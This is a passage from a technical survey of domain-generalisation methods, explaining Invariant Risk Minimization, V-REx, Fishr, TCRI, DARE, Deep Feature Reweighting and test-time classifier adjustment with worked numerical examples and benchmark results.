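
where $s_{ii}$ is the similarity between the two versions of image $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to negative $j$. Normally every temperature $\tau_{ij}$ equals $\tau_0$. A lower temperature increases the pressure to push a similar negative away.

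The new method trains a domain classifier on the features and uses it to estimate $w_{ij}$, the probability that images $i$ and $j$ come from the same domain. With $K$ domains it sets

$$\tau_{ij} = \max\big(\tau_0 + \beta(1/K - w_{ij}),\ \tau_{\min}\big).$$

With two domains, $\tau_0=0.5$ and $\beta=0.4$, a negative that is 90% likely to share the image's domain gets a temperature of 0.34, and one that is 10% likely gets 0.66. If both have a similarity of 0.5 to the image, the first contributes about twice as much to the sum. The extractor therefore has to separate images from the same domain, which domain information cannot help it do. Unlike in DANN, no gradient from the domain classifier reaches the extractor. Once the domains cannot be told apart, every temperature returns to $\tau_0$.

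The experiment was small, and the paper calls its results preliminary. It used a linear classifier fitted to 69 labelled examples to tell coloured 3s from 5s, with red and blue digits in training and green ones in the test. Ordinary contrastive training scored 78.4% on green digits, and the better version of the new method scored 81.9%. Adding an MMD penalty gave 68.8% and adding DANN gave 70.0%, both worse than using no constraint.

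The same experiment also measured how accurately a separate classifier could identify the training domain from the features. Among the methods that do not require knowing in advance what will vary, the one that uses only negatives from the same domain had the lowest domain accuracy, at 49.6%, which is no better than chance. Yet its digit classifier scored only 72.8% on green digits. The new method scored nine points higher on green digits, with a slightly higher domain accuracy of 52.0%. Randomly changing the colours during training did far better than both on green digits, at 97.8%, with a domain accuracy of 49.0%, but it requires knowing in advance that colour will vary.

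## The case for features that share one best classifier

The distribution of features can differ between domains without causing any errors. Suppose one hospital treats more advanced cancers than another, so more of its patches contain irregular cells, but irregular cells are equally strong evidence of tumour in both. DANN and CORAL would penalise this difference, even though the same final layer is best for both hospitals. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) instead proposed letting the distribution of features change while requiring the best prediction from them to be the same in every training domain.

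The idea comes from the study of causation. If a label depends on its causes in the same way everywhere, the best prediction from those causes stays the same when they become more or less common, but the best prediction from the label's effects, or from things that accompany it, can change. In photographs of cows and camels, for example, 80% of the cows might stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. A researcher who keeps the two countries' photographs separate can see that the background is unreliable evidence. ERM pools the photographs and loses this information.

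Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the point with a cause $X_1$, a target $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 = N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1),$$

where each $N$ is independent noise with the given variance, and $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ the weights 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. Only this last rule is safe if a new domain can change $X_2$ arbitrarily. Matching feature distributions wouldn't find it, because the variance of $X_1$ itself differs between the domains.

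Formally, for every pair of training domains $e$ and $e'$, the features must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_e}[y\mid h_\theta(x)=z] = \mathbb{E}_{p_{e'}}[y\mid h_\theta(x)=z]$$

at every feature value $z$ that occurs in both. The condition places no restriction on feature values that occur in only one domain, and one of the main objections to the method exploits this.

Changes in label frequency also alter the correct probability of "coyote" for a blurry photo, so even the animal's shape violates the condition.

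### From a two-level problem to a penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this condition into an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\sum_{e=1}^{K} R_e(\theta,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\theta,\bar w)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The inner level finds the best final layers for each domain, given the features. The outer level searches for the extractor with the lowest total loss among those for which the same final layer is best in every domain. Solving this exactly would require refitting $K$ final layers after each change to the extractor, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty.

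An obvious penalty is the squared distance between the shared layer $w$ and each domain's best layer, but it fails on the example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Let the extractor output $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and let the final layer be $(1,0)$, which ignores the second feature. The right answer is $c=0$. In the domain with $\sigma^2=10$, the best layer for nonzero $c$ is $(0.09,\,0.91/c)$, so the squared distance is about $0.83(1+1/c^2)$. The distance is 0 at $c=0$ but grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, so gradient descent moves away from the right answer.

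They avoid this by not solving for the best layer at all. For squared error, the best layer satisfies $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]w=\mathbb{E}[hY]$, and the penalty can measure how far $w$ is from satisfying that equation:

$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{p_e}[hh^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}_{p_e}[hY]\big\rVert^2 .$$

In the example this equals $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to 0 at $c=0$. The vector inside the norm is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$, so the same idea extends to other losses.

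One loophole remains, and CORAL has it too: halving the features and doubling the final layer's weights cuts the penalty, here to a quarter, without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the classifier. This costs nothing in principle, because the extractor can adapt to any fixed non-zero layer, and they show that even a single number is enough. Their practical method, IRMv1, multiplies all the logits $s(x)$ by a dummy classifier $v$ fixed at 1:

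$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}\bigg[R_e(\theta,w)+\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial v}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_e}\,\ell\big(v\,s(x),y\big)\Big|_{v=1}\Big)^{2}\bigg].$$

The derivative shows whether scaling all the logits up or down would lower the loss in domain $e$. It is positive if the network is too confident there and negative if it is not confident enough.

Training never updates $v$. The penalty's gradient goes to the weights that produce the logits, which means the whole extractor and also the network's own last linear layer, since IRMv1 treats that layer as part of the features. So although IRM states its condition in terms of a classifier, it meets the condition mainly by changing the features. (On frozen features, the same penalty can change only the final layer.)

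The computer calculates the penalty by multiplying estimates of the derivative from two separate batches, because squaring a noisy estimate from one small batch gives too large a value on average.

### Colored MNIST by hand

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test IRM. The network has to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agrees with its final label 75% of the time. Its colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

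If an input takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ and agrees with the label with probability $p$, its best log-odds weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

| | Training domain A | Training domain B | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ | $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ | $\ln(0.1/0.9)=-2.20$ |
| Shape | $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Colour and shape are independent given the label, so the best logit is the sum of their contributions. ERM pools the training domains, where colour matches the label 85% of the time, and gives colour a weight of 1.73. Shape's weight is only 1.10, so the classifier follows colour whenever the two conflict. It should be right 85% of the time in the training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain.

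Next, the IRMv1 penalty. For a classifier that uses one input with weight $a$, the derivative works out as $a(\hat p-p)$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to its own prediction. With colour alone at weight 1.73, $\hat p$ is 0.85, and the derivatives are

$$1.73\,(0.85-0.90)=-0.087\quad\text{and}\quad 1.73\,(0.85-0.80)=+0.087.$$

With shape alone at weight 1.10, both derivatives are 0.

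The penalty changes the outcome only if its weight $\lambda$ is large. ERM's solution, which uses both inputs, has an average loss of 0.354 and an average squared derivative of only 0.0033. Using shape alone gives a loss of 0.562, so ERM's solution has the lower total unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 62.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks and reported these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

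| | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy exceeded 85%, the most that colour and shape alone allow, presumably because the network memorised some of the flipped labels. On the test domain, IRM's accuracy was about six percentage points below the greyscale network's.

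But the figure of 66.9% depends on information about the test domain. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings, including $\lambda$, partly by accuracy on that domain. Training is also unreliable. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a public attempt to reproduce the result, reached more than 60% on the test domain after much tuning, but the outcome varied with the random seed. If the penalty was too heavy, the network gave every image the same output and its accuracy stayed at 50%. Such a network can have a penalty of zero, because scaling logits of zero leaves them unchanged.

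### Methods that equalise something else

Other methods keep the goal of a stable relation between features and labels but equalise a different quantity. David Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), equalise the risks, which is another name for the average losses $R_e$. Ordinary robust training prepares a network for mixtures of the training domains. REx also allows negative weights, which extrapolate beyond them. On Colored MNIST, colour alone has a risk of 0.336 in domain A and 0.509 in domain B. Weights of $-1$ and $2$ give 0.68, worse than the 0.56 that shape alone has under any weights that sum to 1. The simpler version, V-REx, penalises the variance:

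$$\Omega_{\text{V-REx}}=\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_K).$$

For colour alone this variance is 0.0075, exactly the average squared derivative in IRMv1.

V-REx and IRM differ when some domains are noisier than others. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the correct rule has a squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so V-REx gives it a penalty of 25 even though it satisfies IRM's condition. Equal risks do identify the causal weights under stronger assumptions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains a proof for linear prediction with squared error, provided the noise has the same variance in every domain and the domains differ enough. According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), V-REx's designers claim that it is robust to covariate shift in cases where IRM can easily fail. In *Risk Variance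 Penalization* (2020), Xie, Ye and colleagues considered V-REx's theoretical basis weak and modified the method slightly to penalise the square root of the variance.

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, equalise the variance of the gradients. For each training image $i$ in domain $e$, the computer calculates the gradient $g_e^i$ of that image's loss. It then finds the variance of each gradient component within the domain and compares these variances across domains:

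$$V_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(g_e^i-\bar g_e\big)^2,\qquad \Omega_{\text{Fishr}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}\lVert V_e-\bar V\rVert^2 .$$

To save memory and time, they usually compute the gradients for the final layer only. The penalty still changes the extractor, because these gradients depend on the features. With two classes, the gradient for the weight on feature $h_j$ is $(\hat y-y)h_j$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted probability.

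The final layer's constant term has the gradient $\hat y-y$, and Ramé and colleagues prove that matching this gradient's variance across domains amounts to matching the domains' mean squared errors. Fishr thus includes a form of V-REx. Fishr's other components take the features into account. Near a minimum, gradient variances approximate how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so Fishr also favours solutions where a small change to the weights has similar effects in every domain. This argument assumes the weights are at a minimum for all the training domains at once.

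The table compares the three quantities on Colored MNIST, for colour alone with ERM's pooled weight and for shape alone.

| Method | Quantity it equalises | Colour alone, domains A and B | Shape alone, domains A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Derivative for the dummy classifier (target: 0) | $-0.087$ and $0.087$ | 0 and 0 |
| V-REx | Average loss | 0.336 and 0.509 | 0.562 and 0.562 |
| Fishr | Gradient variance, constant term only | 0.0925 and 0.1625 | 0.1875 and 0.1875 |

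All three methods prefer shape here if the penalty is strong enough, although shape has the higher loss in both training domains.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, address a different weakness. If a label has several causes, a network can satisfy IRM's condition with only some of them, and a new domain might change the ones it left out. TCRI trains two sets of features. The general features $\Phi$ feed a final layer shared by all domains. The specific features $\Psi$ join them in a separate final layer for each domain. The objective is

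$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}\Big[\alpha R_e(\Phi)+(1-\alpha)R_e(\Phi,\Psi)+\lambda\lVert\nabla_w R_e(\Phi)\rVert+\beta\,D(\Phi,\Psi\mid y)\Big].$$

The third term is IRM's condition, measured on the shared final layer. The term $D$ uses kernels to measure how strongly $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ depend on each other among examples with the same label. Penalising $D$ discourages the network from splitting the causes between $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, because two causes of the same label generally become dependent once the label is known. After training, only $\Phi$ and its final layer remain.

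Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that $\Phi$ recovers all the causes and nothing else if the data follow the paper's causal graph and the features fully satisfy both the invariance and independence conditions. They acknowledge that $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ can swap roles if the label's effects also predict it equally well in every training domain. That could happen on Colored MNIST if colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in both training domains. On synthetic and real data, they report average accuracy close to that of other methods and better accuracy in the worst domain.

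### How many domains IRM needs

The original guarantee for IRM covers only linear models, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes. With $d$ inputs and $r$ independent features, it requires more than $d-r+d/r$ training domains that differ enough from one another, which is more than seven domains for ten inputs and five features. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

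Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that the method can fail when there are too few domains. In their model, the stable features of each class follow the same normal distribution in every domain, and the averages of the $d_e$ spurious features depend on the domain. They assume unlimited data, so the failures come from the training objective.

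Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1. In domain A, the first averages $+2$ for one class and $-2$ for the other, while the second carries no information. In domain B, these roles are swapped. Neither feature has the same best weight in both domains, but their sum averages $\pm2$ with variance 2 in each, so its best weight is 2 in both. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's invariance constraint, and IRM's objective favours including it because it lowers the loss. In a new domain where the first feature reverses and the second is again uninformative, the sum pushes predictions towards the wrong class.

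Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear data, IRM's best solution ignores the spurious features if and only if there are more training domains than spurious features. With three training domains, as on PACS, IRM could therefore ignore at most two spurious features, and real photographs probably contain many more. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training domains, which fits IRM's success there, although the proof assumes normally distributed data and Colored MNIST's data aren't.

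Kamath and colleagues prove a more favourable result under different assumptions. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, and their probabilities are analytic (very smooth) functions of the parameters that distinguish the domains, then almost any two domains are enough to identify the right set of invariant predictors. This result applies to the original two-level problem, in which the classifier on top of the features can be any function. For the linear version behind IRMv1, their proof requires infinitely many domains.

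Rosenfeld and colleagues show a further problem with deep extractors by constructing one that outputs only the stable features when an input lies close to the training data, and all the features otherwise. It almost matches the ideal solution on the training domains, so the penalty is nearly the same for both. With 1,000 spurious features and one reasonable definition of "close", the two differ on about three training inputs in $10^{14}$. In a sufficiently distant domain, however, the network behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it misclassifies about 97% of inputs. The same construction works against V-REx and similar methods.

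This proves that the objective permits a bad solution, but not that training would find one. Such an extractor has to change its behaviour abruptly at the edge of the training data, which gradient descent may not tend to produce. The extractor is closely related to the over-matching example of Shui and colleagues, which also satisfies IRM's condition. Their smoothness penalty would discourage an abrupt change, so it is a possible but unproven remedy.

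### What IRMv1 fails to check

IRM requires the right prediction at every feature value, while IRMv1 tests only whether scaling all the logits would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues show that errors at different feature values can cancel out in this test.

Their example reduces Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. Under squared error, the best solution that IRMv1's condition allows predicts 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate $+1$, and 0.29 when only shape does. The correct values are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training domain, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. In both domains, the first prediction is too high and the second is too low, and the errors cancel exactly in the derivative.

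| Loss (half the squared error) | ERM | IRM | IRMv1's condition, enforced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training domain | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test domain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Here IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and strengthening the penalty increases that reliance. Adding training domains in which colour agrees more than 72% of the time does not change the solution.

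The failure is less severe than it looks from the losses, because all three solutions still follow shape whenever shape and colour conflict. They therefore classify every image the same way and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained actual networks on this version of the problem, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on the test domain. It did clearly better than ERM on the original Colored MNIST.

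Choosing $\lambda$ is a more practical difficulty. In finite samples, the measured correlations are always slightly off, so a strict constraint tends to leave only the useless predictor that outputs zero. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this by changing the agreement rates in three training domains by at most half a percentage point. A moderate $\lambda$ can tolerate such errors, but they know of no principled way to set it without test data.

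They also find that when two features are both stable but only one can be used, the full two-level version of IRM picks the one with the lower training loss, which can be worse in a new domain. In their example the harm is small, a loss of at most 0.50 against 0.47.

### When the stable features determine the label

IRM's success on Colored MNIST depends on Arjovsky and colleagues having flipped a quarter of the labels. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare IRM with ERM on two versions of the dataset. IRM does far better with the flipped labels, but no better when the digit's shape determines the label. In the second version, colour adds no information beyond shape, so a network that keeps both already satisfies IRM's condition.

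They give a simple example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The label equals the first input. The second input agrees with the label most of the time, at a rate that varies between domains. A linear classifier makes no training errors if its weight on the first input is larger than the size of its weight on the second. Weights of 1 and 0.9 work as well as 1 and 0, and both classifiers count as invariant when the loss is the error rate. Even infinitely many training domains wouldn't distinguish them. But if a new domain gives the second input values far outside its training range, only the classifier that ignores that input is sure to stay correct.

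Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the features retain. If the second input agrees with the first 90% of the time, the classifier with weights 1 and 0.9 produces scores with an entropy of about 1.47 bits. The classifier that uses only the first input produces scores with an entropy of 1 bit, so the bottleneck favours it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with IRM's condition fixes key failures of this kind and preserves IRM's successes where the stable features only partly determine the label.

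Ahuja and colleagues show that in linear classification, no algorithm can succeed under arbitrary shifts, and that the guarantee requires the stable features to take the same range of values in training and in new domains. Linear regression doesn't need this restriction.

They believe that stable features determine the label in most datasets labelled by people. If so, IRM would not help on many image benchmarks. Arjovsky and colleagues had similarly argued that when people label an image by looking at it, the relation between image and label is often stable already, so ERM should do well. They expected invariance to matter more when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a network has to predict a biopsy result from an X-ray. The use of human labels may partly explain why IRM has not improved on ERM in controlled benchmark comparisons.

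More recent research on invariance includes *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), which extends IRM to data without labels. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) most directly addresses the requirement of perfect invariance. It proves a bound on the test-domain loss that holds even when invariance is only approximate, with separate terms for the violation of invariance and for estimation error. But the method needs samples from the test domain, so the bound doesn't cover domain generalisation.

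## The case for changing only the final layer

Most of the methods so far train the extractor, either to make the features look alike in every domain or to ensure that the same final layer is best for all domains. In the 2022 paper that introduced DARE, Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ordinary training (ERM) may already produce good enough features, and that the harder problem is finding a final layer that works in a new domain. Their main evidence is that refitting the final layer on ERM's features, with help from target-domain data, brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on every domain.

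They therefore want researchers to study feature learning and robust prediction separately. With frozen features, each image becomes a fixed list of numbers, and fitting a linear classifier to those lists is ordinary logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, and the result depends much less on the random seed or the training schedule. A well-funded laboratory could also publish the features of a large network once, and other researchers could then test classifiers on them without training a deep network. Older theorems about linear classifiers apply directly to frozen features, although they can only guarantee how well a final layer performs given the features, not that the features are any good.

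Rosenfeld and colleagues don't want to abandon end-to-end training, and they note that the classifier on top need not be linear.

### Domain-Adjusted Regression

Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE) treats each domain as a distorted copy of one shared set of underlying features. It undoes each training domain's distortion separately and then fits a single classifier to the results. If the features $h$ in domain $e$ have mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$, the correction is

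$$\Sigma_e^{-1/2}(h-\mu_e).$$

DARE whitens each domain's features, which gives every feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between features. CORAL also makes covariances match across domains, but it does so by training the extractor, which may discard whatever differs between domains. DARE rescales existing features, and an invertible rescaling loses no information.

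The difficulty is that nobody knows the mean or covariance of the unseen domain. DARE handles the two in different ways.

For the mean, let $\beta$ hold the final layer's weights, with one column per class. The logits for whitened features are

$$\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}(h-\mu_e)=\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}h-\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e .$$

The last term is the same for every image in the domain. If it is also the same for every class, subtracting it has no effect on the predictions, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. DARE therefore skips the subtraction and instead requires the final layer to give all $C$ classes equal probability at each training domain's mean:

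$$\min_\beta\sum_{e=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{p_e}\,\ell\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}h,\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1C\mathbf{1}\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues hope the new domain's mean will also have almost no effect on the predictions. In practice, they replace the constraint with a penalty of weight $\lambda$. Accuracy was almost the same for every $\lambda$ of 1 or more, and lower without the penalty. They also tried estimating the test mean from the training domains, which did much worse because the means vary a lot between domains.

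The covariance allows no such shortcut, since a wrong covariance changes the logits by a different amount for each image. DARE uses the average of the training domains' whitening matrices as its guess:

$$\bar W=\frac1K\sum_{e=1}^{K}\Sigma_e^{-1/2},\qquad \text{prediction}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\bar W h\big).$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared this guess with the matrix computed from the test domain. The squared error, relative to the size of the true matrix, was between 1.6% and 9.4% for eleven of the twelve domains in OfficeHome, PACS and VLCS, and 21.7% for the twelfth, the sketches in PACS. Some of this agreement probably comes from how the researchers estimate covariances. Many domains have fewer images than features, so the researchers mix each covariance with a small multiple of the identity matrix, which makes all the estimates more alike.

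### A worked example with one feature

Suppose the extractor produces one feature $h$, which measures how irregular the cells in a patch are. In every hospital, the true irregularity $\epsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the log-odds of tumour are $2\epsilon$. Hospital A's images give $h=\epsilon$, but hospital B's give $h=3\epsilon$.

The best weight on $h$ is 2 in hospital A and $\tfrac23$ in hospital B, so a linear extractor could satisfy IRM's condition only by dropping $h$. DARE divides $h$ by 1 in hospital A and by 3 in hospital B. The feature is then $\epsilon$ in both hospitals, and its best weight is 2 in both.

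At a new hospital where $h=2\epsilon$, the right correction is to multiply by $\tfrac12$, but DARE multiplies by $\tfrac23$, the average of 1 and $\tfrac13$. A patch with $h=2$ then has a logit of $2\times\tfrac23\times2=2.67$, which means a 94% probability of tumour. The correct probability is 88%, so DARE classifies the patch correctly but with too much confidence.

The constraint had no effect here because both means were zero. If hospital B's values had averaged 3, with the same spread, the whitened mean would be $3/3=1$. The constraint would then require $\beta\times1=0$, so the classifier would lose its only feature. In a real network the loss is much smaller, because three training domains can rule out at most three directions in a space of 2,048 features.

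Those three directions can still matter. If hospital B's average is higher because it treats more tumours, the shift contains information about the label, and a uniform prediction at the mean is wrong. Similarly, the average features at a camera that photographs mostly coyotes will resemble a coyote's, yet DARE requires equal probabilities for all the animals at that average. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test DARE on TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset in DomainBed.

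### What the minimax theorem assumes

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE is minimax, which means that no other linear predictor has a lower worst-case error over a certain set of test domains. Their model generalises the example above:

$$h=A_e\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{p_e}[\epsilon]=b_e,\qquad \text{log-odds of the label}=\beta^{*\top}\epsilon .$$

The matrix $A_e$ and the mean $b_e$ depend on the domain, while the true weights $\beta^*$ do not. The covariance of the features is not enough to determine $A_e$, because rotating $\epsilon$ before applying $A_e$ would leave that covariance unchanged. The proof therefore assumes that the matrices $A_e$ have the same input directions (right singular vectors) but differ in their output directions and scales.

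Under this model, DARE's solution for linear regression is $\beta^*$ after removing every direction in which the training domains' means vary. In the theorem, an adversary chooses the test domain after seeing the classifier. The adversary may change the domain freely in the directions that DARE removed. In the other directions, the error in the guessed covariance must be small enough that the true weights still do better than weights of zero. A further condition limits how much that error can mix the two sets of directions, and the test mean can have length at most $\rho$.

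If there is no such mixing, DARE's worst-case squared error in the log-odds is

$$(1+\rho^2)\,\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2 .$$

DARE's worst case under this guarantee is no better than that of a classifier that ignores the image and always outputs log-odds of 0, because the adversary can make the guessed covariance almost bad enough to ruin DARE's predictions. DARE does better when the guess is good, but only experiments can show how often that happens.

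A second theorem assumes that some directions never change. Under this assumption, DARE finds the best predictor once there are as many training domains as directions in which the means vary, which is one fewer than IRM needs. With fewer domains, its extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of training domains, if most of the variation lies in a few directions. Earlier analyses of invariant prediction did not guarantee gradual improvement below the threshold.

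### DARE's benchmark results

For the experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with ERM, froze its features and fitted five kinds of linear classifier to them. Group DRO gives more weight to the domain with the highest loss. Reweighted ERM only corrects for domain size, so that a large domain doesn't dominate. Averaging their scores over the test domains gives these accuracies:

| Final layer on the same ERM features | OfficeHome | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
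|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.3 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 40.2 |
| DARE | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

On one of the four photo collections in VLCS, DARE scored 62.5% against 66.1% for ERM, so Rosenfeld and colleagues slightly overstate its results when they say it consistently matches or beats earlier methods. DARE weights the domains equally, so reweighted ERM is the fairest baseline. Compared with that baseline, whitening and the constraint add about two points on OfficeHome, less than one on PACS and DomainNet, and nothing on VLCS.

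They also found that IRM did better on frozen features, and they take this as a sign that such methods, when they work, mostly improve the final layer. But IRM's accuracy fell as they increased its penalty, and they attribute its gain mainly to reweighting the domains. The experiment is therefore better evidence for weighting domains equally than for IRM.

Whitening made the domains' best classifiers more alike. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each domain and measured the cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Whitening raised the similarity on PACS from around 0.8 to 0.9. On VLCS it rose the most, from between 0.20 and 0.44 to between 0.59 and 0.72, but accuracy did not improve. A shared best classifier does not seem to be enough by itself to improve accuracy, at least when the correction for the test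 domain is approximate.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

DARE has to infer from the training domains which features will stay reliable. The task is easier for a researcher who knows what the spurious feature is and has some data in which it is not correlated with the label. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses such data in a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR).

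The first stage is ordinary ERM on the full training set. The second stage freezes the feature extractor, discards the final layer and fits a new one to a small dataset with the same number of images from every group.

On Waterbirds, the two groups whose background matches the bird have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, and the two mismatched groups have only 184 and 56, so the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. If the extractor represents bird and background as separate features that are independent given the label, the best log-odds weight on the background is $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$. In data balanced across the four groups, the background agrees with the label half the time, so the best weight is $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$, and a final layer retrained on such data can ignore the background without any change to the features.

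Kirichenko and colleagues build a balanced set from the validation data by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing an equally large random sample from each of the others. They do this ten times, fit a final layer to each balanced set and average the weights. Because each set is small compared with the number of features, they add an $\ell_1$ penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero.

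| | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, DFR | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The average accuracies, which weight each group by its share of the training data, fall by about four points because background and gender help classify images in the majority groups. DFR's worst-group accuracy is close to that of Group DRO applied to the whole network. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but used group labels for every training image.

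To examine the features more directly, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for an ERM network, and from 38.4% to 94.0% for a network trained without any mismatched birds. Both networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds, even though they relied on the background when one was present. Their pretraining on ImageNet may have helped, but networks without pretraining gave similar results on other datasets. The main exception was a synthetic dataset in which a simple handwritten digit predicted the label perfectly and the stable feature was the harder distinction between cars and trucks.

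DFR requires information that pure domain generalisation does not provide. Someone has to know that the background is the problem, label it, and find enough birds on mismatched backgrounds. Domain labels can't replace this knowledge. On Colored MNIST, for example, colour still matches the label in 85% of images when equal numbers are taken from the two training domains, and balancing the data properly requires knowing about colour. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for spurious correlations use group labels, at least to choose their settings. They also describe a 2023 extension that avoids group-balanced data by giving more weight to held-out training examples with a high loss.

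Retraining the final layer also has limits when the features themselves favour the wrong cue. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture, and when shape and texture conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified images by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its final layer on versions of the photographs with the original textures removed, which took minutes on one processor and raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those altered images raised it to 81.4%.

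### Adjusting the final layer as test images arrive

The final layer can also be adjusted after training. Iwasawa and Matsuo propose the test-time template adjuster (T3A) in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*. T3A leaves the feature extractor unchanged and replaces each class's weights in the final layer with a prototype, a typical feature vector for that class, computed from the test images seen so far.

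The images have no labels, so T3A sorts them by the class that the original classifier predicts. Gather AI's *Test-Time Adjustment*, a tutorial, gives the calculation. If $S_k$ is the set of feature vectors collected for class $k$, the prototype and the new logit for an image with features $z$ are

$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{s\in S_k}s,\qquad \text{logit}_k=z^\top c_k .$$

Suppose the collected coyotes have the features $(4,1)$ and $(2,3)$ and the bobcats $(1,4)$ and $(1,2)$. The prototypes are $(3,2)$ and $(1,3)$. A new photo with features $(2,1)$ gets a logit of 8 for coyote and 5 for bobcat. The adjustment takes little compute because it needs no gradients. But it depends on the first predictions being mostly right, because each bobcat mistaken for a coyote moves the coyote prototype towards the bobcats.

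Despite the paper's title, T3A is a form of test-time adaptation, so its scores don't belong in the same ranking as DARE's.

### Several clusters for each class

A linear layer gives each class one weight vector. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, argue that this suits features that look the same in every domain, but not features that form a separate cluster in each one. Their method, GCDG, replaces the linear layer with a model of where each class's features lie. For class $c$, the model is a mixture of $M$ normal distributions:

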